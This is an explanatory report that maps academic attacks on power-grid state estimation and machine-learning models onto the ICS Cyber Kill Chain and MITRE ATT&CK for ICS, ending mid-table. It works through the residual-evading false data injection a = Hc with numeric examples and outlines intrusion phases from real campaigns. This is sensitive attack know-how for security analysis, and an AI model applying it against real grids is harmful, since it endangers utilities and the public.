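# Mapping academic power grid attacks onto the ICS Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&amp;CK for ICS

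## Grid machine learning and the attacks studied against it

An electric power grid depends on an industrial control system (ICS), which is the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run a physical process such as generating and delivering electricity. Meters in substations send readings to a control centre, where software combines them into a picture of the grid that operators act on. Since 2009 researchers have studied what happens when an attacker changes the readings. They began with attacks on state estimation, which infers the grid's voltages and angles from imperfect measurements, and from 2018 they also studied attacks on machine-learning models.

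Most academic papers on attacks against grid machine learning start at the point where the attacker can already alter the data. Practitioners who investigate real intrusions start much earlier, and two of their frameworks, the ICS Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, describe the steps that lead up to that point. To map a paper's attack onto either framework, a reader needs to know where the altered data sits in the grid's systems and which calculation uses it.

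### From the substation to the control centre

A sensor in a substation takes a measurement, for example on a transmission line or a transformer. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small computer at the site, collects the reading. A control server at the control centre then polls the RTU over radio, telephone line, cable or satellite, at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds in an example from NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Some devices, such as protective relays, can respond to the server's polls directly. Inside the control centre, a local network connects the server to the operators' screens, the engineering workstations and the historian, a database of past readings. Engineers call this whole system supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA).

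To say where a device sits, they commonly use the Purdue model, a scheme from the 1990s that stacks an industrial company's systems in layers, with the physical process at the bottom and the business at the top. A US task force of government, industry and nonprofit representatives reviewed that model and fifteen others, and drew up a version for electricity. SEI ETF's *Reference Architecture for Electric Energy OT and Accompanying Profiles* (2024) has six levels in four zones:

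| Level | Typical devices | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| 5, internet and cloud | Public web and cloud servers | Public |
| 4, business | Office desktops, business servers | Enterprise |
| 3, control centre | SCADA servers, databases, operator workstations | Operations |
| 2, facility | RTUs, gateways, local operator screens | Physical assets |
| 1, subsystem | Protective relays, local controllers | Physical assets |
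| 0, process | Sensors, breaker inputs and outputs | Physical assets |

A buffer segment between Levels 3 and 4, usually with a firewall on each side, separates the office network from the operational network, which carries the control traffic. SEI ETF places a historian, a patch server and a remote-access server in this segment because office staff want production data and engineers want to work remotely. In NIST's example, the corporate network can reach every control centre, and technicians can connect to field sites remotely to troubleshoot.

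### State estimation and the residual test

Meters drift, fail and lose their connection, and they do not directly measure every quantity an operator needs. State estimation deals with both problems by fitting one consistent estimate of the grid's state to all the readings at once. Control-centre staff then use this estimate for contingency analysis, working out what would happen if, for example, a generator broke down.

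Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the relation between readings and grid as z = h(x) + e. Here z is the list of m measurements, x the list of n unknown state variables, and e the measurement errors. The function h comes from the physics of power flow and is nonlinear. Engineers often replace it with a linear approximation, the "DC" model. As Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, explain, the DC model neglects line resistance, takes all voltage magnitudes as equal to their nominal value and assumes small angle differences between neighbouring points of the network. Only the voltage angles remain unknown, and the relation becomes

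z = Hx + e,

where H is a matrix with m rows and n columns that depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The usual estimate is the weighted least-squares solution

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

in which W gives more weight to the more accurate meters.

For example, a toy grid might have one unknown angle and three equally accurate meters. Two meters report the angle itself and the third reports twice the angle, so H is the column vector (1, 1, 2). If the true angle is 0.1 and the meters have no error, the readings are (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). The formula reduces to x̂ = (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6, which gives 0.1.

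The toy grid has three meters for one unknown, and the extra readings make it possible to catch errors. Once the software has x̂, it can calculate the expected meter readings, Hx̂, and subtract them from the actual readings, z. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. Suppose the first meter wrongly reports 0.15. The estimate moves to about 0.108, no single angle fits all three readings any more, and the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, rises from zero to about 0.046. Bad-data detection raises an alarm if this length exceeds a threshold τ. If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, the squared residual, scaled by the meters' variances, follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so engineers can choose τ to give the rate of false alarms they are willing to accept.

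The test assumes that bad readings disagree with good ones. That is reasonable for a broken meter, but an attacker can choose bad readings that agree with the good ones.

### The derivation of Liu, Ning and Reiter

False data injection means altering measurements so that grid software reaches a wrong picture of the grid. Liu and colleagues use the term more strictly, for alterations of one particular form. Let the attacker add a vector a to the measurements, so that the control centre receives z + a, and let a = Hc for some non-zero c of the attacker's choosing. Since the estimator is linear, the new estimate is

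(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c.

The estimate has moved by exactly c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old residual, unchanged. If the original readings passed the test, the falsified ones pass it too, whatever the size of c and wherever the engineers set τ.

If c = 0.05 in the toy grid, then a = (0.05, 0.05, 0.10), and the readings become (0.15, 0.15, 0.30). The estimate is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.60)/6 = 0.15, and the residual is zero, because perfect meters would send the same readings from a grid whose angle was 0.15. The attack also works when the readings are noisy. With readings of (0.11, 0.10, 0.19), the residual has a length of about 0.0135. Adding the same a raises the estimate by 0.05 but leaves every component of the residual unchanged. A lower threshold would therefore produce more false alarms without helping to detect the attack.

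Liu and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on standard model grids with 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators or loads connect. In the largest grid, an attacker who wanted to give one state variable a specific false value usually needed to alter 10 of the 1,122 meters. The number is small because each state variable affects only the measurements near it.

The linear model is a simplification that fits large grids poorly, but the result also holds in the nonlinear model. The 2021 paper *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* gives the corresponding added vector as a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), the difference between what the meters would show in the false state and in the estimated one. The attacker must therefore also know the grid's current estimated state, x̂, whereas in the linear case H and a choice of c were enough.

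The mathematics is sound, but the attack depends on demanding assumptions. The 2009 text assumes that the attacker knows H, and gives the example of obtaining it "by intruding into the control center of the target system", which would be a serious operation in its own right. In the journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) discuss the requirements at greater length and call them strong. H changes often, through planned maintenance and unexpected outages, and the current version is normally available only inside power companies' control centres. Many of the meters are in physically protected substations. Liu, Ning and Reiter also acknowledge that experienced operators might notice something wrong. They call their two attack scenarios "plausible", where the 2009 text called them "realistic". They present the main benefit of the work as exposing a weakness in the estimation method, which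 is a narrower claim than saying the attack could black out a city.

### Where grid operators use machine learning

Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, says that the power sector has used artificial intelligence for decades, from expert systems to today's foundation models. The methods operators use vary considerably by function.

Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning in grid operations. A load-forecasting model uses inputs such as past demand and weather to predict consumption over the coming hours or days, and operators schedule generation and reserves accordingly. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, discusses better forecasts and lists applications in grid operators' operations and planning, including ERCOT's own. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial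 Intelligence*, a brochure from the international engineering association CIGRE, lists load and generation forecasting, maintenance planning and decision support for control-room staff as tasks for which operators can use such models, though this wording doesn't show how many already do.

Machine learning for stability assessment, which judges whether the grid would ride through a sudden disturbance such as the loss of a line, is somewhere between research and operational use. Fully simulating many possible disturbances takes a lot of computing, whereas a trained classifier can quickly give an approximate answer. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mentions two older efforts based on decision trees: a toolbox from the European iTesla project and a method validated on the Entergy system in New Orleans. ISO New England,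 the grid operator for six north-eastern US states, is collaborating with Harvard University on a generative version, according to Zheng's slides, *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*. The same slides say the operator has already developed a weather tool that predicts transmission outages for the control room.

Using machine learning to detect false data is mainly a research subject. Researchers study it because the residual test cannot catch a = Hc, as derived above, but a classifier trained on normal and falsified readings might. Sayghe and colleagues surveyed the methods that academics had proposed by 2020. In August 2026, an IEEE task force still relied on academic studies to discuss such detectors in a chapter on attacks against them. Its *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) also lists the possible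 consequences of a successful attack on each kind of model. An attack on a forecasting model could lead to wrong generation schedules and reserves, and an attack on a security model could let a cyberattack go unnoticed.

These models use different kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues distinguish conventional meter readings, readings from phasor measurement units (fast, time-synchronised sensors) and external data from third-party services, such as weather. State estimation cleans the raw measurements before many of the applications use them. Weather data from an outside supplier never passes through a substation, so an attacker who wants to falsify a forecaster's weather input has different points of entry.

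### Evasion, poisoning and the move to learned models

Machine learning research has its own terms for attacks. An evasion attack alters a trained model's inputs so that it gives a wrong output. In the standard formulation, the attacker looks for a change r to an input x that maximizes the model's error while the size of r stays below a limit, so that the change goes unnoticed. A poisoning attack alters a model's training data so that it learns wrongly. The attacker might falsify readings while the operator is collecting them for training, flip the labels that mark which examples are normal, or break into the server that stores the data. The poisoned model can later give wrong outputs even on genuine inputs.

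Evasion and poisoning overlap with false data injection, which refers to tampering with measurements, whatever software reads them. A falsified meter reading that causes a detector to miss an attack is both false data injection and evasion. If the historian stores the reading and an engineer later retrains a model on it, it is also poisoning.

Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, extended the style of attack from state estimation to machine learning models in general. Their first example was a neural network that classifies voltage signals as normal or as one of three kinds of disturbance. Its accuracy fell from 97.5% on clean test signals to 67.5% after small changes to 40% of the points in each signal. The second was a model that forecasts the energy use of a simulated twelve-storey office building in Seattle from data such as temperature settings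 and occupancy. Its average error rose from 5.29% on clean data to 55.37% after changes averaging 1.86% to the temperature settings and 12.36% to the occupancy figures.

The attacker in these experiments has no access to the target model. Instead, Chen and colleagues trained a substitute on the data, found the input changes that raised its error most, and applied them to the target. They describe the setting as mild and the assumptions about the attacker as very weak. That is fair for knowledge of the model but less obvious for the data, because the paper assumes that the attacker has suitable training data and can change the inputs. Neither example includes a residual test, so the falsified inputs only had to stay close to the originals.

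Models that take grid measurements as input are harder to fool than image models. Early studies borrowed their methods from computer vision, where an attacker can change each pixel independently. Physical laws tie power measurements together, so changing one can make it inconsistent with the others. Zografopoulos and colleagues report a comparison in which a standard image-fooling method, applied to a detector of false data, pushed the residual over the alarm threshold before it fooled the detector often enough to be useful. Researchers then designed attacks that evade both the residual test and the learned detector. These attacks start from an injection that already passes the residual test and adjust it until the detector misses it too. The more often such an attack gets past the detector, the more it tends to weaken the injection's intended effect on the grid.

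The later papers put much more physics into the attack than the 2018 paper did, and their attackers are better at choosing numbers. But they mostly still assume, as Liu and colleagues did, that the attacker can write those numbers into the grid's data. In their review, Zhang and colleagues object that some studies assume by default that an attacker can corrupt a model's input in all cases. They write that "this is not always the case", because an attacker first has to exploit a weakness in a sensor, a communication network, a substation or a control centre. They also argue that such weaknesses exist, and point to the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Those incidents establish that intruders can get into a grid's control systems, but not that the same intruders could have rewritten a coordinated set of measurements and kept it consistent from one polling cycle to the next.

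Even in the toy grid, an attacker who wants to turn (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) into (0.15, 0.15, 0.30) must change all three readings in the right proportion before the estimator uses them. An attacker who controls only some of the readings has fewer false states to choose from. At Levels 0 to 2, changing the readings could mean tampering with equipment at several substations. On the communication links, it means intercepting and rewriting traffic, perhaps on more than one line. In the control centre, access to a single server might be enough, but that server sits behind the buffer segment, on a network that the utility has reasons to watch. Each position requires a different intrusion, with its own way in and its own chance of discovery, before the attacker can change any reading.

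## The ICS Cyber Kill Chain

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) describes an attack in two stages, covering how attackers get into a control system and what they still have to do once they are inside. A utility that discovers an intruder can use the model to judge how far the attack has progressed. Universities still teach the two stages, for example in LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026).

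### What the model took from Lockheed Martin

In 2011 Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin, analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, described an intrusion into an office network as seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the file or program that will carry the attack), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They borrowed the idea from US military doctrine, where a kill chain runs from finding a target to assessing the effect of the strike. Johnson (2016) explains in *The control system kill chain* that it is a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole process, so a defender has to stop only one step.

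By the same reasoning, if an attack needs every link in the chain, an academic paper that starts with falsified readings assumes the attacker has already completed all the earlier links.

Assante and Lee thought the 2011 chain was "not directly applicable" to attacks built for a particular control system, but a good foundation. The chain's last step leaves the intruder inside the network and free to act, which in an office network usually means stealing data. An intruder who wants to disturb a physical process still has most of the engineering to do. Assante and Lee therefore regrouped the seven steps into five phases, called them Stage 1, and added a Stage 2 with three phases.

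### Stage 1: getting in and learning the system

In the **planning** phase, the attacker researches the victim. Much of the information is public, such as company announcements and social media profiles, and the attacker can read it without the victim noticing. The attacker may also probe the company's internet-facing systems. For a control system, the attacker can also research weaknesses in the equipment and ways to disrupt the industrial process. This research gives the attacker the knowledge of the victim's people, networks, accounts and procedures needed to choose a way in.

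**Preparation** consists of targeting, weaponization or both. Targeting means choosing a victim and a method, and weighing the effort against the chance of success and the risk of discovery. Weaponization means modifying a harmless file, such as a PDF, to carry the attack. An attacker who already has a password for the company's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote staff, can skip weaponization. Another might send a weaponized file to many companies and pick a target from those that open it. By the end of this phase, the attacker has a route into the network and any tool needed to use it.

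In the **cyber intrusion** phase, the attacker uses the route to gain initial access, the first foothold in the victim's systems, in three steps. Delivery brings the attacker into contact with the network, for example through an email or a VPN login. The exploit step enables the attacker to carry out malicious actions there, for example through a software flaw or a stolen password. The attacker then installs a remote access program or repurposes software already on the computer. Because repurposing existing software involves no malware, Assante and Lee warn defenders against looking only for malware.

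In the **management and enablement** phase, the attacker sets up command and control, a channel for sending instructions in and getting information out. Without it, a foothold is of little use. Capable attackers often set up several channels so that they keep their access if defenders find one. A channel into a well-protected network may be slow and carry traffic in only one direction at a time. The next phase takes longer and requires dependable access.

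The last phase is **sustainment, entrenchment, development and execution**, which Assante and Lee's diagrams shorten to "Act". The attacker looks for further systems and data, moves from one compromised system to others (lateral movement), captures passwords, copies information out, removes traces and defends the foothold against incident responders. An attacker can learn much of what they need to know about a control system before reaching it, because companies keep information about their engineering and operations on office networks.

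Stage 1 may end when the attacker has broken the security of the control system and can move on to Stage 2. By then the attacker should have both access to the system and knowledge of it. For false data injection, that knowledge includes the matrix H. Liu and colleagues suggested in a single clause that an attacker could get H by intruding into the control centre, but that intrusion would make up most of a Stage 1 campaign.

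### Why the campaign has two stages

Assante and Lee split the campaign into two stages because a predictable physical effect requires close knowledge of the process, the engineers' design decisions and the safety system. Copying a database does not require such knowledge, but an attacker who opens a circuit breaker without understanding the surrounding grid cannot foresee how the protective equipment and the operators will respond. Attackers usually cannot finish designing the attack until they have gained this knowledge in Stage 1. Months may pass between the stages while they build and test the attack.

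The split also separates deliberate attacks from accidents. An intruder scanning a control network may accidentally disrupt communications or make a communication card fail. Assante and Lee place this in Stage 1, as an unintended effect of the "Act" phase, even if equipment stops working. They consider it a serious risk for governments that spy on each other's infrastructure, because the victim may mistake the accident for an attack.

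They allow two exceptions to the order of the stages. An attacker can bypass Stage 1 if the victim has connected control equipment directly to the internet, or if the attacker has already compromised a third party that holds information about the control system and the process. Their example of the first exception is the BlackEnergy malware campaigns, whose operators tried to exploit internet-facing devices.

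These exceptions are limited. An attacker who gets project files from an equipment supplier must still break into the supplier, which Assante and Lee describe as a Stage 1 performed against a different company. Exposed equipment gives an attacker access but not necessarily an understanding of the process, and that access may cover very little of the grid. For example, one exposed remote terminal unit might carry only one of the three readings that the attacker on the toy grid needs. A paper can fairly cite the bypass to explain why its attacker never enters an office network, provided that it says which exception applies, but the attacker must still carry out Stage 2.

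### Stage 2: building, testing and carrying out the attack

In **attack development and tuning**, the attacker builds a capability for one installation and one intended effect. Attackers do most of this work with stolen data, away from the victim, so defenders have little chance of seeing it. Assante and Lee expect only "brazen" attackers, who doubt the operators' ability to notice, to experiment on the live system.

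Much of the academic literature belongs in this phase. Attack development includes calculating the injection a = Hc and searching for input changes that fool a trained model, which Chen and colleagues did using a substitute for the target model.

**Validation** is testing the capability on systems with a similar or identical configuration, which gives the attacker grounds to believe the attack will work. Assante and Lee consider it necessary for any reliable effect. Even an attacker who only wants to overwhelm a system with network scans has to test that the scans do so. For a larger effect, the attacker may have to buy the same control equipment and software that the victim uses, and Assante and Lee suggest that government agencies could watch for unusual purchases. Simulating a false data injection on a standard model grid validates the mathematics of the attack but does not test the means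 of writing the false values into real equipment.

In the **ICS attack** phase, the attacker delivers the capability, installs it or modifies existing system functions, and executes the attack. This may take several coordinated actions. A SANS Institute poster of the same model (2015) sorts them into enabling attacks (trigger or deliver), initiating attacks (modify or inject), and supporting attacks (hide or amplify). Assante and Lee's example of a supporting attack is feeding operators false information about the plant's state so that everything looks normal.

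The attacks in the previous section can fill any of these roles. Falsified readings that conceal a change elsewhere in the grid would be a supporting attack, and so would an evasion attack that keeps a detector from raising an alarm. False readings meant to make operators do something harmful are an initiating attack. A poisoning attack that weakens the detector weeks in advance is closer to an enabling attack.

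### Difficulty and effect

How hard an attack is depends, according to Assante and Lee, on the security of the system, the process it controls, the safety design and the effect the attacker wants. Their difficulty scale has seven labels, which the SANS Institute's poster also carries:

- compromise ICS security
- exfiltrate information
- disrupt the ICS
- damage the ICS
- low-confidence process effect
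- high-confidence process or equipment effect
- successful attack with the option of attacking again

"Confidence" here means the attacker's confidence of getting the intended result. Assante and Lee call simple disruption "significantly easier" than manipulating the process in a designed way or keeping the ability to repeat the attack.

Assante and Lee sort the effects of an attack into loss, denial and manipulation. An attacker can cause a loss of view or of control. View is what the operators can see of the process, and control is their ability to act on it. Denial can apply to view, control or the safety system. Manipulation can apply to all three and also to sensors and instruments. Assante and Lee find manipulation more disturbing than denial of service in an industrial setting, because it could make safety systems fail or lead the process to injure someone.

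False data injection falls under manipulation in the ICS Cyber Kill Chain. Altering readings at the substation is manipulation of sensors and instruments, while altering them in the control centre's database is manipulation of view. Both give operators a false view of the grid. If software acts on the false estimate without an operator's approval, the attacker also gains some influence over control.

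Where a false data injection attack falls on the difficulty scale depends on the attacker's goal. The injection a = Hc has a precise effect on the view, but the scale measures effects on the process, and a wrong estimate doesn't change the grid until someone or something acts on it. An attack meant to make operators reschedule generation in a way that overloads a certain line belongs near the hard end, because the attacker has to predict the operators' response as well as the estimator's. An attacker who only wants operators to stop trusting their screens can send obviously false measurements, which is disruption and requires no knowledge of H. The stealth emphasized in academic papers is useful mainly for the difficult goals, which also require the most Stage 1 work and validation.

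### Havex, a campaign without a physical attack

Havex was a remote-access program that began as a tool for general espionage. Its operators later added modules for finding control-system equipment, and over at least three years they used it to gather information from thousands of sites around the world. Assante and Lee use it to show that a campaign can fit the kill chain without a physical attack.

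One of the operators' three common ways in was an email with a malicious attachment. This mostly reached office networks, where the attackers could learn little about control systems unless the company kept engineering files there. Another was to infect the websites of control-system vendors, so that engineers who visited them picked up Havex. This route mostly reached the buffer segment between the office and operational networks, and went deeper where a company had not separated its networks into layers.

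The most productive route was to replace software installers on vendors' websites with infected copies. An engineer would download the installer on an internet-connected computer and carry it into the control network by hand, past the firewalls. Most of the reported infections were on supervisory-level machines such as engineering workstations and operator screens.

All three routes follow the phases of Stage 1. The attackers researched their victims, prepared a file or a website, delivered Havex, established command and control, and then searched for control equipment and sent back what they found. The website route also contains a second chain, because the attackers had to break into the vendor before they could reach its customers. Parts of this account are reconstruction. Assante and Lee write that the attackers "would have" done reconnaissance, and they acknowledge that forensic evidence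 from control networks is usually sparse.

Assante and Lee knew of no documented Stage 2 activity and called Havex a generally successful Stage 1 attack. Lee held to that view three years later in *Understanding Threats will Promote the "Right Amount" of Security* (Crowther, Lee and Wightman, 2018), which calls Havex "just a spy tool" but notes that the information it collected could serve a future attack. Assante and Lee contrast Havex with Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Investigators believe Stuxnet's operators collected data on the plant for years, then developed, tested and delivered a version that made the centrifuges destroy themselves.

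Havex maps to all of Stage 1 and none of Stage 2. A typical paper on false data injection describes Stage 2 attack development in detail but almost none of the steps before it.

### Is the chain too linear?

Critics of kill chains object that real intruders do not move neatly from one step to the next. WaterISAC's *Industry Expert Suggests the Cyber Kill Chain is Dead* reports Kellermann's argument, from *Cognitions of a Cybercriminal*, that a chain with a fixed beginning and end wrongly implies that attackers eventually leave the network. Kellermann prefers a loop of three phases: recon and infiltrate, maintain and manipulate, and execute and exfiltrate.

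Kellermann criticized the general cyber kill chain, and the industrial version already includes some repetition. Stuxnet repeated the exploit and install steps as it spread, and newer copies sought out and updated older ones inside the plant. The hardest attack on the difficulty scale is one that the attacker can repeat. Still, the diagrams run in one direction, and a reader who treats them as a timetable will misread many campaigns. For coding academic papers, the order of the steps matters less than which steps depend on others. For example, some attacks depend on inside knowledge of the grid, no matter how many visits the intruder needs to collect it.

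### The TU Delft chain and the physical grid

Power engineers raise a more specific objection. Assante and Lee's chain ends when the attacker executes the attack, but a grid may take some time to fail, or may not fail at all. An earlier extension by Hahn and colleagues (2015) added the disturbance of control and the attacker's physical objective. *Advanced Persistent Threat Kill Chain for Cyber-Physical Power Systems* (Presekal, Stefanov and colleagues, 2024) found that this extension lacked specific stages and presented a much longer chain, with 23 sub-stages in six groups.

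The first 14 sub-stages run from reconnaissance to unauthorized control commands. For these the TU Delft researchers drew on existing frameworks, above all MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, which they consider the most complete for the computer and network side. The other nine are new. Seven of them follow events in the grid:

1. The attack changes the grid directly, for instance by disconnecting a line.
2. Other problems follow, such as overloaded lines, low voltage or unstable power flows.
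3. Operators and automatic schemes respond, for example by cutting off some customers to save the rest.
4. If the response fails, equipment begins to drop out in a slow cascade.
5. The grid passes a point of no return, after which failures come too fast to manage.
6. The grid splits up, or its frequency or voltage collapses.
7. A blackout follows.

The last two sub-stages cover social impacts and the restoration of the control systems and the grid.

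Presekal and colleagues tested the chain on the Ukrainian intrusions and on a simulated attack. The simulation connected a standard 39-bus model grid to an emulated communication network with 27 substations. The attacker opened three breakers at one substation, disconnecting three lines, and flooded the substation with traffic so that operators could not quickly close the breakers again. Voltages began to swing, protective relays disconnected more lines, and two generators tripped. By the end, 12 buses had no power and the grid had lost 2,285 MW of load.

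The real cases fill less of the new part of the chain. The tables in Presekal's dissertation, *Advanced Persistent Threat Detection and Correlation for Cyber-Physical Power Systems* (2025), mark the point of no return and the fast cascade as "not applicable" for both the 2015 and the 2016 intrusion. Presekal and colleagues acknowledge that the chain cannot identify every stage when grid measurements are missing, and that it does not yet score any stage numerically. They also write that it makes identification more effective by raising the detail by a factor of 0.64, but that figure is the nine new sub-stages divided by the 14 older ones, so it measures how much longer the list is, not how well the chain helps identify an attack.

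The table below roughly aligns the three chains, with the TU Delft numbering in brackets.

| Lockheed Martin chain | ICS Cyber Kill Chain | TU Delft chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Planning | External reconnaissance (1) |
| Weaponization | Preparation | Weaponization (2) |
| Delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control | Cyber intrusion; management and enablement | Delivery to foothold (3–8) |
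| Actions on objectives | Sustainment, entrenchment, development and execution | Internal reconnaissance to exfiltration (9–12) |
| None | Attack development and tuning | None |
| None | Validation | None |
| None | ICS attack | Blocked responses and unauthorized commands (13–14) |
| None | None | Events in the power system (15–21) |
| None | None | Social impacts and recovery (22–23) |

The power-system rows help someone coding academic papers check claims about consequences. A paper may show that an attacker can shift a state estimate and then mention blackouts in its introduction. The TU Delft chain lists much of what lies between the two: a physical change in the grid, a resulting overload or instability, a failed response and a cascade. A coder can record how many of these the paper simulates and how many it only mentions, but should keep them separate from the attacker's steps. Cascades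 happen within the grid, and operators and automatic schemes carry out load shedding, so counting either as a step the attacker skipped would make almost every paper look less complete than it is.

The rest of the TU Delft chain suits these papers less well. It describes the attack on the physical system as blocking the operators' responses and sending unauthorized commands, so an attack that sends no commands and misleads the operators with false measurements does not clearly fit any row. Assante and Lee's "manipulation of view" covers that case directly.

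The TU Delft chain also has no stage for testing an attack. Presekal's dissertation places the custom malware of 2016 under weaponization, a stage that comes before the intruders have any access to the victim. Presekal and colleagues think that malware partly failed because its makers did not develop it in a suitable test environment with real control devices. On Assante and Lee's chain, this is a failure of validation, which an analyst using only the TU Delft chain could not record.

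## MITRE ATT&amp;CK for ICS

Assante and Lee's chain divides a campaign into a few broad phases, each of which can include many different actions. MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour against industrial control systems, lists those actions. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains the catalogue.

MITRE ATT&CK for ICS grew out of the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. MITRE already had a catalogue for office networks, ATT&CK for Enterprise, and its researchers checked how well attacks on control systems fitted into it. Alexander, Belisle and Steele (2020) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems* that the early steps fitted, because the attackers were moving through ordinary computers, but the later steps did not. Industroyer, the malware behind the 2016 attack, could send commands that open circuit breakers,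 which the Enterprise catalogue did not cover. MITRE therefore built a separate ICS catalogue and gave 103 people from 36 organisations access to it for review.

The ICS catalogue concentrates on Levels 0 to 2, which contain the equipment that runs the physical process. It only partly covers Level 3, the control centre. State estimators and most of the machine-learning models that researchers attack are control-centre software, so they are at the edge of the catalogue's scope.

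### Tactics, techniques and other entries

A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, and a technique is a way of achieving it. For example, an attacker who wants to stop a plant from responding to a fault might suppress its alarms or shut down a device. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. The catalogue also records procedures, the particular ways known groups or malware have used a technique.

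Other entries describe assets and campaigns. An asset is a class of equipment, such as RTUs, that MITRE defines by function because products differ widely between manufacturers. Industries also use different names for the same device, and MITRE reports that version 18 of ATT&CK added a field linking these names. A campaign is a set of intrusions over a limited period with common targets and aims.

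According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the ICS part of ATT&CK version 20, released in October 2026, has 12 tactics, 78 techniques, 26 sub-techniques, 18 assets and 10 campaigns. The Enterprise part is much larger, with 227 techniques and 57 campaigns.

The ICS tactics are:

| Tactic | The attacker's aim |
|---|---|
| Initial Access | Gain a first foothold in the control system's environment |
| Execution | Run code or commands on its equipment |
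| Persistence | Keep the foothold through restarts, password changes and clean-up |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Evasion | Avoid detection |
| Discovery | Find and identify equipment |
| Lateral Movement | Pass from one compromised system to others |
| Collection | Gather knowledge of the process and feedback from it |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
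| Inhibit Response Function | Stop safety systems, protection or operators from responding to a fault |
| Impair Process Control | Manipulate or disable the control of the physical process |
| Impact | Cause loss, denial or manipulation of view, control or safety, or other damage |

MITRE has revised this list several times. Two early drafts had a tactic called Operator Evasion, which would have suited attacks that deceive people in the control room. By 2020 MITRE had dropped it and kept a single Evasion tactic. MITRE had also dropped Privilege Escalation, which was in both drafts, but later restored it.

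### A catalogue has no order

MITRE displays the tactics as columns of a matrix, with Initial Access on the left and Impact on the right. The tactics are labels on techniques, not steps in a sequence, and one technique can have several labels. For instance, an attacker who rewrites a controller's program may be trying to inhibit a response, impair the process or both.

An attack still depends on any phase of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain that a paper skips, but an empty column in the ATT&CK matrix doesn't necessarily mean that a step is missing. For example, an attacker who reaches an RTU directly from the internet may not need lateral movement, and one who needs false readings for only a few minutes may not need persistence. To decide whether an empty column is a gap, a coder has to work out what the attack depends on, and the chain is more useful for that than the matrix.

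ATT&CK for ICS is more useful than the kill chain for telling attacks apart. Opening a breaker and falsifying a voltage reading both belong to the chain's "ICS attack" phase but are different techniques in ATT&CK. Alexander and colleagues describe ATT&CK as a mid-level model, more detailed than the kill chain and more general than a database of software flaws.

### What MITRE accepts as evidence

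MITRE bases most entries on public reports of real incidents so that defenders can concentrate on behaviour they are likely to meet. The 2020 design paper also allows MITRE to include a technique when only confidential sources report its use, or when attackers are probably using it but nobody reports it. MITRE can also include a technique from published research that nobody has seen in use, if it judges the technique useful and likely to be used. Alexander and colleagues give the example of PLC-Blaster, a worm that researchers wrote to run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small rugged computers that control pumps, valves and other machines.

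Academic work seems to have had little influence on the catalogue. López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), reviewed research on PLC attacks and defences and compared it with MITRE's entries. The entry for System Firmware cited Triton, malware that attacked the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but none of the firmware research they had reviewed. They write that the ICS matrix doesn't include techniques based on research findings, and that MITRE confirmed this to them.

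A new academic attack may therefore have no entry because nobody has reported its use against a real plant. If a coder finds no matching technique, the reason may lie in the catalogue rather than the paper. A missing entry also doesn't show that attackers have never tried the attack. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that most incidents never become public, and ten campaigns are a small sample.

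López-Morales and colleagues built an extended catalogue, the ICS² Matrix, to cover the missing research. They started from ATT&CK for ICS and a hybrid matrix that combines it with Enterprise entries, then added six techniques and five mitigation categories from the literature. The resulting matrix has 14 tactics, including Credential Access and Exfiltration, which MITRE's ICS matrix lacks.

One addition came from an attack in which malware on a PLC controls a valve motor so that the motor's sound carries stolen data to a nearby receiver, while the valve keeps working normally. López-Morales and colleagues could place the attack under Exfiltration but found no suitable technique, so they wrote a new one, Exfiltration over Covert Channel. They followed MITRE's format for new entries, with a description, an affected asset and possible mitigations. They cited the academic paper on the attack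 as the example of the technique's use, where MITRE would normally cite an incident.

The six additions were enough to classify all 119 attack methods in the review, so completely unclassifiable attacks may be less common than one would expect from the evidence rule. MITRE writes its techniques broadly enough to cover many products and industries. Academic papers often contribute a new procedure, such as a better way to calculate false readings, for a technique that may already be in the catalogue.

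### Entries that fit false data injection

The technique closest to false data injection is Unauthorized Message, specifically its sub-technique Reporting Message. Reporting messages carry telemetry, meaning data on the current state of equipment or the process, whereas command messages carry instructions for equipment. According to MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), false messages can make a system look normal when it isn't, set off alarms that mislead staff, or disrupt the process. The attacker can send them with software already in the environment, with custom tools, or from a position between two devices.

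Other parts of a false data injection attack have their own entries. Which ones apply depends on where the attacker changes the readings:

| Part of the attack | Closest entry | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the grid model H from engineering files | Data from Information Repositories | ICS |
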